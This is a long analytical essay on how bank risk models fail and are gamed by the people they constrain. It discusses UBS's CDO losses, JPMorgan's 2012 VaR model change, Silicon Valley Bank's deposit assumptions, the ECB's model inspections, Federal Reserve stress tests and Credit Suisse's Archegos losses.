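The Swiss Federal Banking Commission wrote that "no one could have foreseen" the practical consequences of the subprime crisis or the speed at which it developed. In the same report, it called UBS's failure to assess and limit its CDO risk a grave omission that violated Swiss banking law. Both statements can be true, because UBS could have known without predicting the crisis that it had $50 billion of one type of security and no measure of how much it could lose on it.

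There is good evidence that the crisis surprised well-informed people. Rating agencies and supervisors, including the Swiss commission, missed it, and UBS's own subprime analysts did not expect AAA securities to lose value. The available price indices showed no earlier nationwide fall in house prices of that size. Frame and colleagues point out that a stress scenario is not necessarily flawed because reality turned out worse, since holding enough capital to survive any conceivable crash might cost more than it was worth. They add that a warning in 2006 would have forced Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to raise a great deal of capital quickly or lend less, which could have made the crisis worse.

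OFHEO's model underestimated defaults even when researchers gave it the actual house prices, so surprise at the fall in prices does not explain its failure. Nor does it explain why several firms reduced their exposure from mid-2006 with much the same public information as everyone else. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management did better, and they therefore reject the description of the crisis as a "hundred year flood" that hit all banks in the same way. Their result is evidence that preparation mattered, but not that anyone could have predicted when the crisis would happen.

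UBS could have started with a large loss and worked back to what would cause it, instead of starting with the forecast. A 20% fall in the value of $50 billion of securities costs $10 billion. Even if hedges had covered the first 2% to 4% of losses on the whole holding, they would have paid only $1 billion to $2 billion. In the simplified CDO above, super senior tranches lose 20% when mortgage losses reach about 6.1%, only half a percentage point above the point where the tranches' losses begin. Managers might well have dismissed mortgage losses of 6% as unrealistic, as they did other harsh assumptions, but they would have had to defend a specific claim about mortgages that the bank's analysts could have disputed.

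The CDO desk was also convinced that it could sell the tranches or buy more protection at short notice. UBS could have tested this by trying to sell some of them, without forecasting the housing market. It could also have limited their face value. The holding grew during the first half of 2007, so even a limit set at the end of 2006 would have reduced the eventual loss.

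## What happens when those a model constrains can influence it?

UBS's traders built up a huge holding of securities that added nothing to the bank's VaR. People can exploit a model without changing it, by choosing positions whose risk it understates. They can also get the model or its assumptions changed so that the same positions appear less risky. Either way, a model that estimated risk well when validators first tested it can become misleading once people's profits depend on its results.

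### Choosing what the model underrates

Suppose the trading desk with the $300,000 VaR also sells insurance against a rare event. It earns $8,000 a day and must pay $10 million if the event happens, which has a 0.1% chance each day. The contract's 99% VaR is zero, because the chance of a loss on any day is far below 1%. In 78% of years there is no payout and the desk earns $2 million. But payouts average $2.5 million a year, so the bank loses money on the contract in the long run. Backtesting is little help, because even a year with a payout will usually add only one exception.

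Traders can exploit a model's error without knowing it exists. Suppose 100 securities are equally risky and equally profitable. The model's estimates of their risk are right on average, but each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20%. A desk that wants the most profit for a given amount of measured risk will buy the securities with the lowest estimates. The ten lowest will be about 35% too low on average, so the desk can take on roughly 50% more risk than its limit was meant to allow. A validator who tested the model on all 100 securities would correctly find no bias.

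A validator therefore needs to test the positions that the desk chose, and to keep testing as the desk changes them.

### JPMorgan halves its measured risk

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios, run from London, held credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. In January 2012 the growth of this portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit while a new VaR model for the office awaited approval. According to the US Senate subcommittee that later investigated, they were told in an internal message that the new model would cut the office's VaR by 44%.

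An analyst in the office had developed the model, in work that began in 2011, before the breach. The traders believed, with some reason, that the old model overstated their risk, so the proposal may have been made in good faith. But the people whose positions had broken the limit had built the replacement and pressed for its quick approval.

JPMorgan had an independent Model Review Group to check such models. According to the bank's own report on the affair, the group required only limited backtesting and did not examine the results closely enough. It knew that staff ran the model by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets, and it approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which the office never finished doing. The bank's investigators also found some evidence that the group had hurried because of pressure from the office.

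The group approved the model on 30 January and let the office apply it from 27 January. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach ended without the office selling any positions.

The model also contained mistakes. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), JPMorgan partly blamed the later loss on a spreadsheet formula that had lowered the VaR. The formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10 / 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 / 105, or 9.5%. The error halved the measured volatility wherever it occurred. The bank could not determine how much it lowered the total VaR, partly because it was unclear whether the error affected every instrument.

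A replica coded from the written specification would probably have exposed the faulty formula. A comparison with the old model would have given the reviewers a reason to look for an error, though it would not have identified the error alone. They knew that measured risk was about to fall by almost half while the positions stayed the same, and they could have asked the developers to explain each part of the difference.

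The portfolio then grew quickly, from a net face value of $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. Other controls failed along with the VaR model. The portfolio breached the bank's risk limits more than 330 times between January and April, and managers often raised or ignored those limits, so they might have raised the VaR limit too if the model had stayed the same. But they would have had to decide openly to accept twice as much measured risk, and the new model let them avoid that decision.

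Another of the bank's models, used to calculate capital, gave a much better warning. In early 2012 it estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. An official in the office dismissed the result as "garbage", but the portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The close match was partly luck, because the figure was an estimate of an extreme loss, not a forecast. Still, the office had a challenger to its VaR and chose the more convenient number.

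Traders also influenced the prices used to measure their losses. Many of the derivatives had a range of reasonable prices, and the traders increasingly chose prices at the end of the range that favoured them. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million. Like the outdated CDO prices of 2007, such prices can keep losses out of a backtest.

In May 2012, JPMorgan went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. By early 2013 it had changed models again. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* cited a news report that this was at least the fourth model used for the positions since January 2012. The bank said the latest change had hardly affected its average VaR, but even harmless changes make a model harder to test. Four models in about 15 months would each have been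 in use for roughly 80 trading days, and a correct 99% VaR should average less than one exception in that time.

### Silicon Valley Bank lengthens its deposits

In the second case, a bank changed an assumption about its customers. Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as those companies raised money and deposited it. By the end of 2022, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure. The bank had put much of the money into long-dated mortgage securities, which carried little risk of default but lost value when interest rates rose.

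One measure of that danger is the economic value of equity, the present value of a bank's assets minus the present value of what it owes. To estimate how this value changes with interest rates, analysts use duration, roughly the percentage by which something loses value when rates rise by one percentage point. A bond's duration follows from its scheduled payments. A deposit's duration is harder to determine because the bank has to estimate how long customers will stay. They can withdraw their money tomorrow but may leave it for years at little or no interest. If they leave it, the deposit becomes more valuable to the bank when rates rise, since borrowing elsewhere would cost more.

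A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. Its assets have a duration of 5. If interest rates rise by two percentage points, the assets lose about 10% of their value (5 × 2%), or $10 billion. The effect on equity depends on the assumption about deposits.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in the value of deposits owed | Fall in the value of equity |
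|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $0 | $10 billion (100%) |
| 2 | $3.6 billion | $6.4 billion (64%) |
| 4 | $7.2 billion | $2.8 billion (28%) |

If the bank had a limit of 30%, changing the assumed duration from 2 to 4 would bring it back within the limit. If all the customers left at once, the bank would have no equity.

The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its own limits on this measure on and off since 2017. Supervisors could see this too, because a Federal Reserve report for the fourth quarter of 2021 mentioned a breach. In April 2022 the bank increased the assumed duration of its deposits, based on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The model then showed less interest-rate risk, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* notes that "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet".

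Banks routinely estimate the duration of their deposits, and a longer estimate can be correct, but the evidence for this one was poor. Most of the deposits had arrived recently, so the bank had little history of how these depositors behaved. The depositors were also unusually similar to one another. Interest rates were rising fast, which gives customers a reason to move their money and so shortens the duration of deposits.

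The bank was poorly equipped to notice a bad assumption because it did not backtest its interest-rate model, ran few sensitivity tests and lacked an adequate independent team to challenge its assumptions. Reports of the breaches went to the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them. The board had set its own limit on a different measure, the effect of interest rates on the next year's income, and that limit covered only a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no adjustment for risk.

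From March 2022 the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, because its managers had become more worried about losing income if rates fell. Removing the hedges lengthened the duration of its securities. The managers expected the longer deposit duration in the new assumption to offset this, so an unsupported estimate helped them justify taking more risk.

**The liquidity test.** Later that year the bank did much the same with a different model. It had to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive 30 days of withdrawals in its own stress test. It repeatedly failed the test from July 2022, and by the end of August the shortfall was about $18 billion. In October the bank changed how it estimated the cash needed for unused loan commitments and for payments within the day. The changes reduced the 30-day requirement by about $8 billion and $5 billion, together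 more than two-thirds of the August shortfall.

The Federal Reserve could not establish why managers made the October changes. The managers had also begun to borrow more and arrange new sources of cash, so they were not relying on the model alone. Supervisors knew about the changes and planned to assess them in a 2023 review. In the preliminary findings of that review, they criticised another assumption more strongly: that a large share of withdrawals in a crisis would come only after the first 30 days.

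On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion the day after that. The two amounts came to about 85% of all deposits. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

The bank lost time because of the altered assumptions. In April 2022 it could still have kept its hedges, sold some securities or raised capital before anyone was alarmed. Supervisors also lost time, telling the bank only in November 2022 that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable, and they had not finished lowering the related rating when it failed. The altered assumptions did not create the bank's losses, however, and a run that fast might have ruined it whatever its models had shown.

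### Do weaker banks report lower risk?

Two notorious cases could be exceptions. Several groups of researchers have looked for the same behaviour in large datasets, comparing banks that have more to gain from a low estimate with those that have less.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied how often banks' trading losses exceeded the VaR they had reported. Banks with less equity capital had significantly more of these exceptions in the following quarter. In their first draft, Begley and colleagues reported that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity was followed by three times as many exceptions. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading operations and when the financial system was under stress.

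A bank with a correct 99% VaR would have about 2.5 exceptions a year on average. Three times as many, about 7.5, is the rate expected when VaR is 19% too low.

Banks can lower their reported risk through their choice of modelling methods, without falsifying anything. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected details of how banks calculate VaR, including the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data. Reported risk differed systematically with these choices, and banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks with a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk even though their actual market risk was higher. A validator who examined any one of these choices might find it defensible.

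Several US banks often share a large loan to a company, and each estimates the same borrower's probability of default. Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared these estimates to separate differences in banks' estimates from differences in their customers' risk. They found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The pattern remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, so it did not simply reflect permanent differences between banks' methods. Across a loan portfolio, the gap in the probability of default was as large as one percentage point, which could raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third, for example from 10% to 13.3%.

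Plosser and Santos also compared the estimates with the interest rates on the loans. The estimates from banks with little capital explained less of the variation in rates, so they seem to have been less informative as well as too low.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that began using their own models to set capital for loans. The banks moved their portfolios to the new system in stages after 2007, so some loans had capital requirements based on a bank's model while others still had standard ones. The models' estimated probabilities of default were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Loans made under the new system had lower risk weights than those made under the old one, yet more of them defaulted and the losses were higher.

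An honest developer could have underestimated defaults in those years, because a severe recession followed soon after the reform. Honest error does not as easily explain why banks charged higher interest rates on loans made under the model-based system, although their models rated those loans as safer. The people setting prices apparently recognised a risk that was missing from the figures sent to supervisors.

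**Overriding the model.** John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied a case in which a model could have been accurate and still made no difference. For each of 916 CDOs, the pooled securities that did so much damage to UBS, they recalculated how large a AAA tranche a leading rating agency's main model supported. The agency had often allowed a larger one. The biggest upward adjustments went to CDOs for which the model supported only a small AAA tranche.

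In the simplified CDO from the previous section, the top tranche made up 60% of the pool and began to lose money when mortgage losses reached 5.6%. If the agency let the issuer enlarge that tranche to 70%, the tranche would begin to lose money at 5.2%. The issuer, which paid the agency, could then sell more securities with the best rating.

Analysts may have good reasons to depart from a model, such as knowledge of a manager's skill that no formula includes. But the agency later downgraded the CDOs with large adjustments more severely than the others. If such reasons had been the main cause of the adjustments, the two groups should have performed about equally well. Griffin and Tang could not observe the analysts' motives, but they found that the likely legitimate factors explained little of the adjustments.

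### Caution and honest disagreement

Some banks have instead greatly overstated their risk. Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang took daily VaRs and trading results for the six largest Canadian banks from charts in the banks' annual reports. With a correct 99% VaR, losses should have exceeded the estimate on about 74 of the 7,354 days they studied, but they did so on only two. The researchers concluded that the banks were extremely cautious and had also underestimated how much gains and losses in different businesses would offset each other.

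This is strong evidence that banks don't always understate their risk, but it doesn't contradict the findings on weak banks. A bank with plenty of capital loses little by reporting a VaR that is too high, and its managers avoid having to explain exceptions to a supervisor. When capital is scarce, overstating VaR may force the bank to sell positions or issue shares. The incentive to understate risk therefore grows in a crisis, when supervisors most need accurate figures.

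Low capital and a low VaR can also coincide when nobody has tried to influence the model. If markets become turbulent and a bank loses money, its equity falls, and if its VaR reacts slowly, it will have more exceptions in the next quarter. Earlier sections gave evidence that banks' VaRs adjust too slowly, so this is a serious alternative to the explanation that Begley and colleagues favour. They tried to address it by using a jump that the Basel rules create in the benefit of under-reporting, and the results again fitted a deliberate effort to save capital.

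Reasonable choices about data and method also explain many of the gaps between banks in the supervisors' exercises with hypothetical portfolios. Two banks that share a loan may have different records of past defaults, or one may know the borrower better. Plosser and Santos best answer this objection, because such differences would not normally widen whenever a bank's capital fell. Even so, a pattern across many banks is poor evidence of what any one of them intended. A supervisor can act on the pattern without proving intent, by requiring banks to justify the choices that lower their capital and checking those choices first.

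### Penalties and control over changes

The Basel backtest was meant to make understating VaR unprofitable, and it roughly does so for moderate errors. A VaR that is a quarter too low should produce about ten exceptions a year. The multiplier then rises from 3 to 4, and 0.75 × 4 is 3, so the bank needs as much capital as if it had reported the correct VaR. But the multiplier stops at 4, so a bank that understates VaR by more than a quarter still saves capital, as in the earlier example of a bank that reported half the correct VaR. To remove the gain for errors of every size, the multiplier would have to keep rising in proportion to the error, and a supervisor cannot measure the error precisely from a year of data.

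A second defence is to control when and how a bank may change a model. Under European Union rules, a bank needs its supervisor's permission in advance if a change to a credit model would lower the risk-weighted assets that the model covers by 15% or more, or lower the whole group's by at least 1.5%. Smaller changes need only notification. Because the thresholds apply to reductions, they direct scrutiny to the changes that a bank has most reason to want. But a bank could still make several small reductions, which supervisors would have to add up to notice the combined effect.

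Such rules cover models that set capital. JPMorgan's VaR limit and Silicon Valley Bank's limit on interest-rate risk were internal, so the banks' own managers had to protect them. One simple protection is to rescale the limit whenever the model changes:

new limit = old limit × (new estimate / old estimate), with both estimates made for the same positions.

Suppose the example desk has a limit of $250,000 and a VaR of $300,000, and a new model puts the VaR at $150,000. Rescaling the limit in proportion reduces it to $125,000, so the desk must still sell a sixth of its holdings. If the old model was too cautious, managers can raise the limit afterwards, but they have to defend that choice as a decision to take more risk. Rescaling doesn't correct a model that was already wrong, or prevent traders from picking positions because the new model understates their risk.

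There is little evidence on how well control over changes works in general. At JPMorgan, the change passed both a formal approval process and an independent review group.

### Limits that use no bank model

Regulators also set minimum capital requirements that a bank cannot lower by changing its own model. Under the Basel output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what they would be with the supervisors' standard weights. Leverage limits, which ignore risk weights, serve the same purpose.

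Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets. Its risk-weighted assets are $120 billion under the standard weights and $100 billion under an accurate internal model. It needs capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets. The table shows the capital it needs if its model becomes too optimistic, with no other limit, with a leverage limit of 4% of total assets, and with the output floor instead of the leverage limit.

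| Risk-weighted assets under the bank's model | Model alone | With leverage limit | With output floor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 billion (accurate) | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $80 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8.7 billion |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion | $8.7 billion |

The floor limits the bank's gain from an overly optimistic model to $1.3 billion, but the bank can still make that gain, so it needs validators.

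Standard weights and leverage limits are also crude models, and banks can exploit them through their choice of assets. If every ordinary company loan has a weight of 100%, a bank that is short of capital will prefer the riskier ones, which pay more interest. Under a leverage limit, a Treasury bond needs as much capital as a risky loan. Michael Grill, Jan Hannes Lang and Jonathan Acosta-Smith studied European banks that faced a leverage requirement and found that those it affected moved towards riskier assets. The shift was modest, and the benefit of the banks' extra capital outweighed it. That supports using a leverage limit alongside risk weights, since each limits the exploitation that the other encourages.

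Countries are introducing the output floor at different speeds. The European Union began at 50% in January 2025 and raised the floor to 55% in 2026, with the full 72.5% due in 2030 and some concessions lasting longer. Britain's rules are due to start in January 2027. Canada moved faster but stopped at 67.5% in 2025 and postponed further increases indefinitely. It is too early to know whether the full floor will make banks more honest in their modelling or only make distorting the models less profitable.

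The United States already has a stricter version for its largest banks, which must meet their requirements under both the standard weights and their own models. The March 2026 proposal would end the use of internal models for lending, so those banks would have none to distort. The proposal was part of a package covering banks of all sizes, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In November 2025, US regulators adopted a rule loosening the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. They argued that the requirement had become the main constraint too often and discouraged banks from holding and trading Treasury bonds.

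None of these limits would have dealt with the danger at Silicon Valley Bank. At the end of 2022 its CET1 ratio was 12%, compared with an average of 10% at similar banks. Standard weights reflect the chance that a borrower will default, which was low for its mortgage securities. The bank also classed most of its securities as held to maturity, so it could carry them at historical cost while their market value fell. A limit on the deposit assumption itself would have been more relevant. Under one method in the Basel Committee's 2016 standard on interest-rate risk, a bank may treat no more than half of its deposits from large businesses as stable and may assume that the stable part stays for no more than four years on average. A bank could still be wrong within those limits, but it could not keep lengthening the assumed life of its deposits until a breach disappeared.

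## Has independent challenge made bank models better since 2011?

JPMorgan's faulty VaR model and Silicon Valley Bank's altered deposit assumption both came after the 2011 American guidance, so effective challenge has not ended such failures. Two bad cases are weak evidence about bank models in general. The best evidence comes from Europe, where the ECB inspected models that banks were already using, with supervisors' permission, to calculate their own capital requirements.

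### Two hundred inspections

The ECB started the project in 2016 with the national supervisors of the euro area. It wanted to know whether banks' models met legal requirements and whether differences between their results reflected real differences in risk. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of the banks it supervised directly. The investigations covered nearly every model for market risk and for counterparty risk, the danger that a trading partner defaults while owing the bank money. Banks had too many credit models for the ECB to inspect them all, so it chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst.

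A typical team had eight or nine supervisors and consultants. They asked for data in a standard format, ran the same tests at every bank, read the documentation and interviewed staff. This took about 14 weeks on average. Experts from the ECB or another country's supervisor then checked the draft report so that similar faults would be treated alike. Later comparisons across banks sometimes produced further findings.

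The project produced more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation. The ECB graded each one by its actual or potential effect on the bank, and about 30% fell into the two most serious of four grades. The table shows how often an investigation produced at least one such finding.

| Type of model | Investigations | Share with a serious finding |
|---|---:|---|
| Loans to households and small firms | 85 | 67% on the probability of default; 95% on the loss after a default |
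| Loans to larger companies and banks, specialised lending | 76 | 96% on default or loss estimates |
| Market risk | 31 | About 60% on the VaR method |
| Counterparty risk | 8 | 63% on validation |

More than 70% of the investigations into household and small-firm models found no serious fault in how banks calculated default rates, and the ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, some with restrictions. Banks did much worse at estimating the loss after a default. A bank may wait years to learn how much it will recover from a defaulted borrower, and some banks left unfinished recoveries out of their data while others counted only the money received so far. For large companies, the main difficulty was that few default, so banks had little data.

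In market-risk models, inspectors often found missing or crudely modelled risk factors, rough approximations of prices and poorly cleaned data. Most of their findings on backtesting concerned the daily profit or loss that banks compared with VaR.

### Simple errors in default rates

Some of the faults need only a pocket calculator to explain. In one of the ECB's examples, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while its yearly default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. European law requires the bank to average the seven yearly rates:

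(25/500 + 30/800 + 35/1,200 + 40/1,500 + 45/1,800 + 50/2,100 + 55/2,400) / 7 = 3.1%.

Several investigations found banks dividing all the defaults by all the borrowers instead:

280 / 10,300 = 2.7%.

The second figure is 11.5% lower because it counts every borrower equally, whatever the year. This gives more weight to the later years, when the bank had more borrowers and a smaller share of them defaulted. Banks tend to grow in good times, so this method lets those years dominate the estimate. A statistician could still defend equal weighting, and a validator who checked only the arithmetic would have passed the figure.

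Other banks counted customers who owed nothing and had no credit line. If 30 out of 1,000 borrowers default, the rate is 3%, but adding 200 customers with nothing to default on lowers it to 2.5%. The choice of years can matter even more. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6% for 2005 to 2017 and 0.8% for 2013 to 2017. The shorter period meets the legal minimum of five years but leaves out the financial crisis.

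Each of these errors reduces the capital a bank needs, which fits the earlier evidence that banks prefer low estimates. But the ECB chose the examples to show how it corrected underestimates, so they cannot establish whether most errors are underestimates.

### How much risk had the models missed?

The ECB followed up with 253 formal decisions, about three-quarters of which restricted a model's use or adjusted its results. It estimated that risk-weighted assets under the inspected models would rise by 12%, from €2,248 billion to €2,523 billion. The median bank's CET1 ratio would fall by about half a percentage point. If banks needed capital equal to 10% of risk-weighted assets, the extra €275 billion would require another €27.5 billion.

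Only part of the increase came from banks underestimating their risk, which is how the ECB (2021) explained it in its press release. The total also includes the effect of model changes that banks had requested and the ECB approved during the inspections. The ECB also set minimum values where it distrusted a model but could not measure the error. For example, if a bank expects to lose 30% of an unsecured loan after a default, the true figure is 35%, and the ECB imposes a minimum of 45%, the correction is three times as large as the error. Other findings arose because national supervisors had read the same law differently.

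The 12% could also be too low, since it leaves out most of the effect of faults that banks had yet to correct. It is a rough measure of how wrong the models had been, although it is a good measure of how the inspections changed capital requirements.

The ECB also calculated that its measures would bring banks' estimates of losses on similar loans closer together. Much of this convergence comes from the minimum values. If one bank estimates 25% and another 40%, a minimum of 45% raises both estimates to 45% without improving either model.

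The inspectors mainly tested whether models complied with the rules, so the ECB went too far when it argued that there should be no doubt about the models' reliability once banks had corrected all the findings. OFHEO's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed even though it was itself the rule. In the ECB's 2026 reverse stress test, some banks' results again responded unusually weakly to a worsening economy, although that exercise did not test the capital models directly.

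### What had the banks' own validators missed?

The 5,800 findings are not a count of validators' mistakes. Supervisors had approved the same models. The ECB chose which credit models to inspect partly by using the results of banks' own validation and audits, so validators had probably already criticised some of them. In those cases, the bank may have been slow to act on a fault its validators knew about. Validators also could not see the models at 64 other banks, and the ECB did not publish the first version of its guide to the rules until February 2017.

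The ECB did examine validators' work directly, in a review of how 55 banks managed their credit models. It used questionnaires, documents and short visits, and recorded 45 findings that required binding corrections. Fourteen concerned internal validation, more than any other subject. Banks often lacked some of the necessary tests, or adequate thresholds for judging the results. In the earlier lending example, 120 borrowers defaulted when the model had predicted 80. If the bank has not decided in advance how big a gap requires action, a validator can report the result accurately and the model can still stay in use unchanged.

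Validation of counterparty-risk models looked especially weak, with findings in all eight investigations. Developers still did most of the backtesting and comparison with other models, and validators at four of the eight banks did not challenge that work enough.

Comparing validators' findings with the ECB's would give a better measure of the validators' skill. Suppose the ECB finds 29 faults in a model and the validators had already recorded 10 of them. If the two groups searched independently, the validators catch about a third of all faults (10/29). If the validators had recorded 15 faults in total, the model has an estimated 15 / (10/29), or about 44. Together the two groups found 34 different faults, so about 10 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If validators and inspectors tend to overlook the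 same faults, the true number is higher.

### The power to stop a dividend

The Federal Reserve had a harsher way to make banks improve. Under the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review, which began in 2011, it examined large banks' plans for dividends and share buybacks. It could reject a plan if the bank would have too little capital in a severe recession, or make a "qualitative objection" if the bank's assumptions or methods were unreasonable, even if the bank had plenty of capital. It announced its objections publicly, and the bank then needed permission to pay any dividend.

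The Federal Reserve said in the Federal Register (2019) that it had wanted to give banks a strong incentive to correct the poor risk management it saw during the financial crisis. The penalty also gave validators more influence, because a manager who ignored their findings put the dividend at risk.

The Federal Reserve did not often object to banks' capital plans. Averages in *Bank Stress Testing, Human Capital Investment and Risk Management* (Schneider, Strahan and Yang, 2023) imply 12 outright objections in 199 yearly tests of individual banks from 2013 to 2019. Another 22 plans went ahead on condition that the bank made improvements. These figures include banks that fell short on capital as well as those with poor methods. In a separate study, Schneider, Strahan and Yang found that large trading banks faced the toughest tests and failed more often than other banks, even though they planned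 more cautiously.

The Federal Reserve exempted simpler banks from qualitative objections in 2017 because it judged that the burden on them outweighed the benefits. In March 2019 it voted four to one to phase out the objections for the rest, with Governor Lael Brainard dissenting, according to RegReport's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won’t use ‘qualitative objection’* (2019). Thirteen of the 18 banks in that year's exercise became exempt immediately. The other five all had foreign parents, as Dodd Frank Update reported, and most of the remaining exposure to objections ended after 2020.

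The Federal Reserve's main reason for the change was that by 2018 most banks met its expectations or came close. This is weak evidence that their models had improved, because the Federal Reserve both set the standard and judged the results. Supporters of the change argued that an unexpected public objection could unsettle markets and that examiners should deal with poor planning through ordinary supervision. One opponent replied that the objections helped protect the integrity of the data that banks used in their tests. Ordinary supervision can also be slow, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank.

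### Did stress-tested banks take less risk?

Schneider and colleagues used online job advertisements to study how banks responded to the tests. Advertisements for risk-management staff rose from about 12,000 in 2010 to more than 70,000 in 2019. Larger departments do not necessarily produce better models, so the researchers also looked at what happened to risk.

One study followed 38 banks from 2010 to 2021 and compared each with itself over time. When a bank was due for a test the following year, the share of its job advertisements that asked for stress-testing skills rose by 0.29 percentage points, about a quarter of the 1.2% average. Advertisements for other risk jobs did not change significantly. Banks that failed a test, or passed only conditionally, also sought more stress-testing staff afterwards.

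The researchers then used share prices to estimate how much of its market value each bank would lose in a severe market fall. The average was 43.2%. When a bank's share of stress-testing job advertisements was one standard deviation higher (a large difference), the expected loss was 0.74 percentage points lower, or about 42.5% for an average bank. The bank's shares also moved slightly less with the wider market, but their overall volatility did not change significantly. The improvement came from jobs that required an advanced degree or quantitative skills.

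The return on assets also fell, by about 0.2 percentage points, after a similar increase in advertisements for highly skilled stress-testing staff. That is more than a fifth of the average return. The researchers attribute the drop partly to higher salaries and partly to banks taking less risk.

The researchers interpret the fall in risk as an effect of the hiring. They argue that a risky bank would normally want more risk staff, so the true benefit may be larger than their estimate. But supervisors might have pressed a bank to hire specialists and reduce its risks at the same time, so risk could have fallen without the new staff. The researchers partly address this by accounting for each bank's test results. Advertisements are also an imperfect record of hiring and leave out consultants, on whom banks worldwide spent $29 billion in 2015, up from $16 billion in 2007. The evidence supports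 a modest reduction in risk, but the study did not measure whether the banks' models became more accurate.

Demand for stress-testing staff declined after 2017. Schneider and colleagues worry that the end of public qualitative assessments will weaken banks' investment in skilled people. But banks would also have advertised fewer jobs once they had built their teams, so the decline alone does not confirm this concern. The published version, *Bank stress testing, human capital investment and risk management* (Schneider, Strahan and Yang, 2025), adds that large banks may have invested too little in such staff because they were considered too big to fail.

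### Credit Suisse had the warnings

Better models and more staff help only if the bank acts on the problems they reveal. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when one client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay its debts. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for the bank's board after more than 80 interviews, describes almost a year of warnings.

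Archegos used contracts called swaps, under which Credit Suisse paid it the gains on chosen shares and Archegos owed the bank any losses. The bank held a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos could not pay. In 2019 the bank cut the standard margin from an average of about 20% of the shares' value to 7.5%. The deposit then stayed fixed in dollars, so if $100 million of shares doubled in price, the $7.5 million deposit covered less than 4% of their new value.

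From the spring of 2020, the bank's estimates of its possible losses were far above its limits. One model estimated "potential exposure", the most the bank would lose if Archegos defaulted, excluding the worst 5% of outcomes. The other estimates came from stress scenarios.

| Date in 2020 | Measure | Estimate | Limit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| April | Potential exposure | Over $200 million | $20 million |
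| 22 July | Severe share-price crash | $828 million | $250 million |
| August | Potential exposure | Almost $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September | Milder "Bad Week" scenario | Almost $500 million | $250 million |

Staff distrusted the potential-exposure figures because the bank had changed the method that January. The crash scenario gave them a second estimate, also far over the limit. Credit Suisse then changed the measurement before it changed the position, as JPMorgan had in 2012. The business side persuaded risk managers to judge Archegos by the milder scenario, which the bank did until February 2021. Archegos still exceeded the limit, and in early 2021 the bank doubled the limit to $500 million.

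Individual employees did object. The analyst who covered Archegos complained that the unit managing the risk lacked people willing to refuse a client, and that a former salesperson ran it. After another client's default cost the bank $214 million, it created a committee of senior managers, which discussed Archegos in September 2020. The committee set no deadline for action and did not return to the subject for almost six months. O'Donnell (2021) reported that a junior risk analyst urged a colleague to "try and act soon", warning that all of Archegos's brokers would try to get out at the same time.

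In February 2021, Credit Suisse staff calculated that applying the margin rules from Archegos's other account to its swaps would require another $3 billion. The head of the unit asked for looser rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in excess margin that it could have tried to keep. Archegos defaulted a week later. Thomas Gottstein, the bank's chief executive, told reporters that staff had discussed Archegos but had not escalated the problem, according to Fortune (2021).

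The investigators found no fraud by the bank's own staff. They thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank, but concluded that the bank's systems had identified the danger. In the terms of the 2011 guidance, some of the challengers were competent but had too little influence. The models' highest estimate in 2020 was less than a sixth of the eventual loss, although Archegos's holdings at the bank more than doubled between September and March. Even so, the models gave managers far more warning than UBS got in 2007 from a VaR that left out its riskiest securities.

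### What does the checking cost?

Inspecting models takes a great deal of skilled work. If every member of the ECB's teams worked full-time during the on-site visits, the 200 investigations took more than 500 person-years. This estimate excludes the later checks and the time of the banks' own staff.

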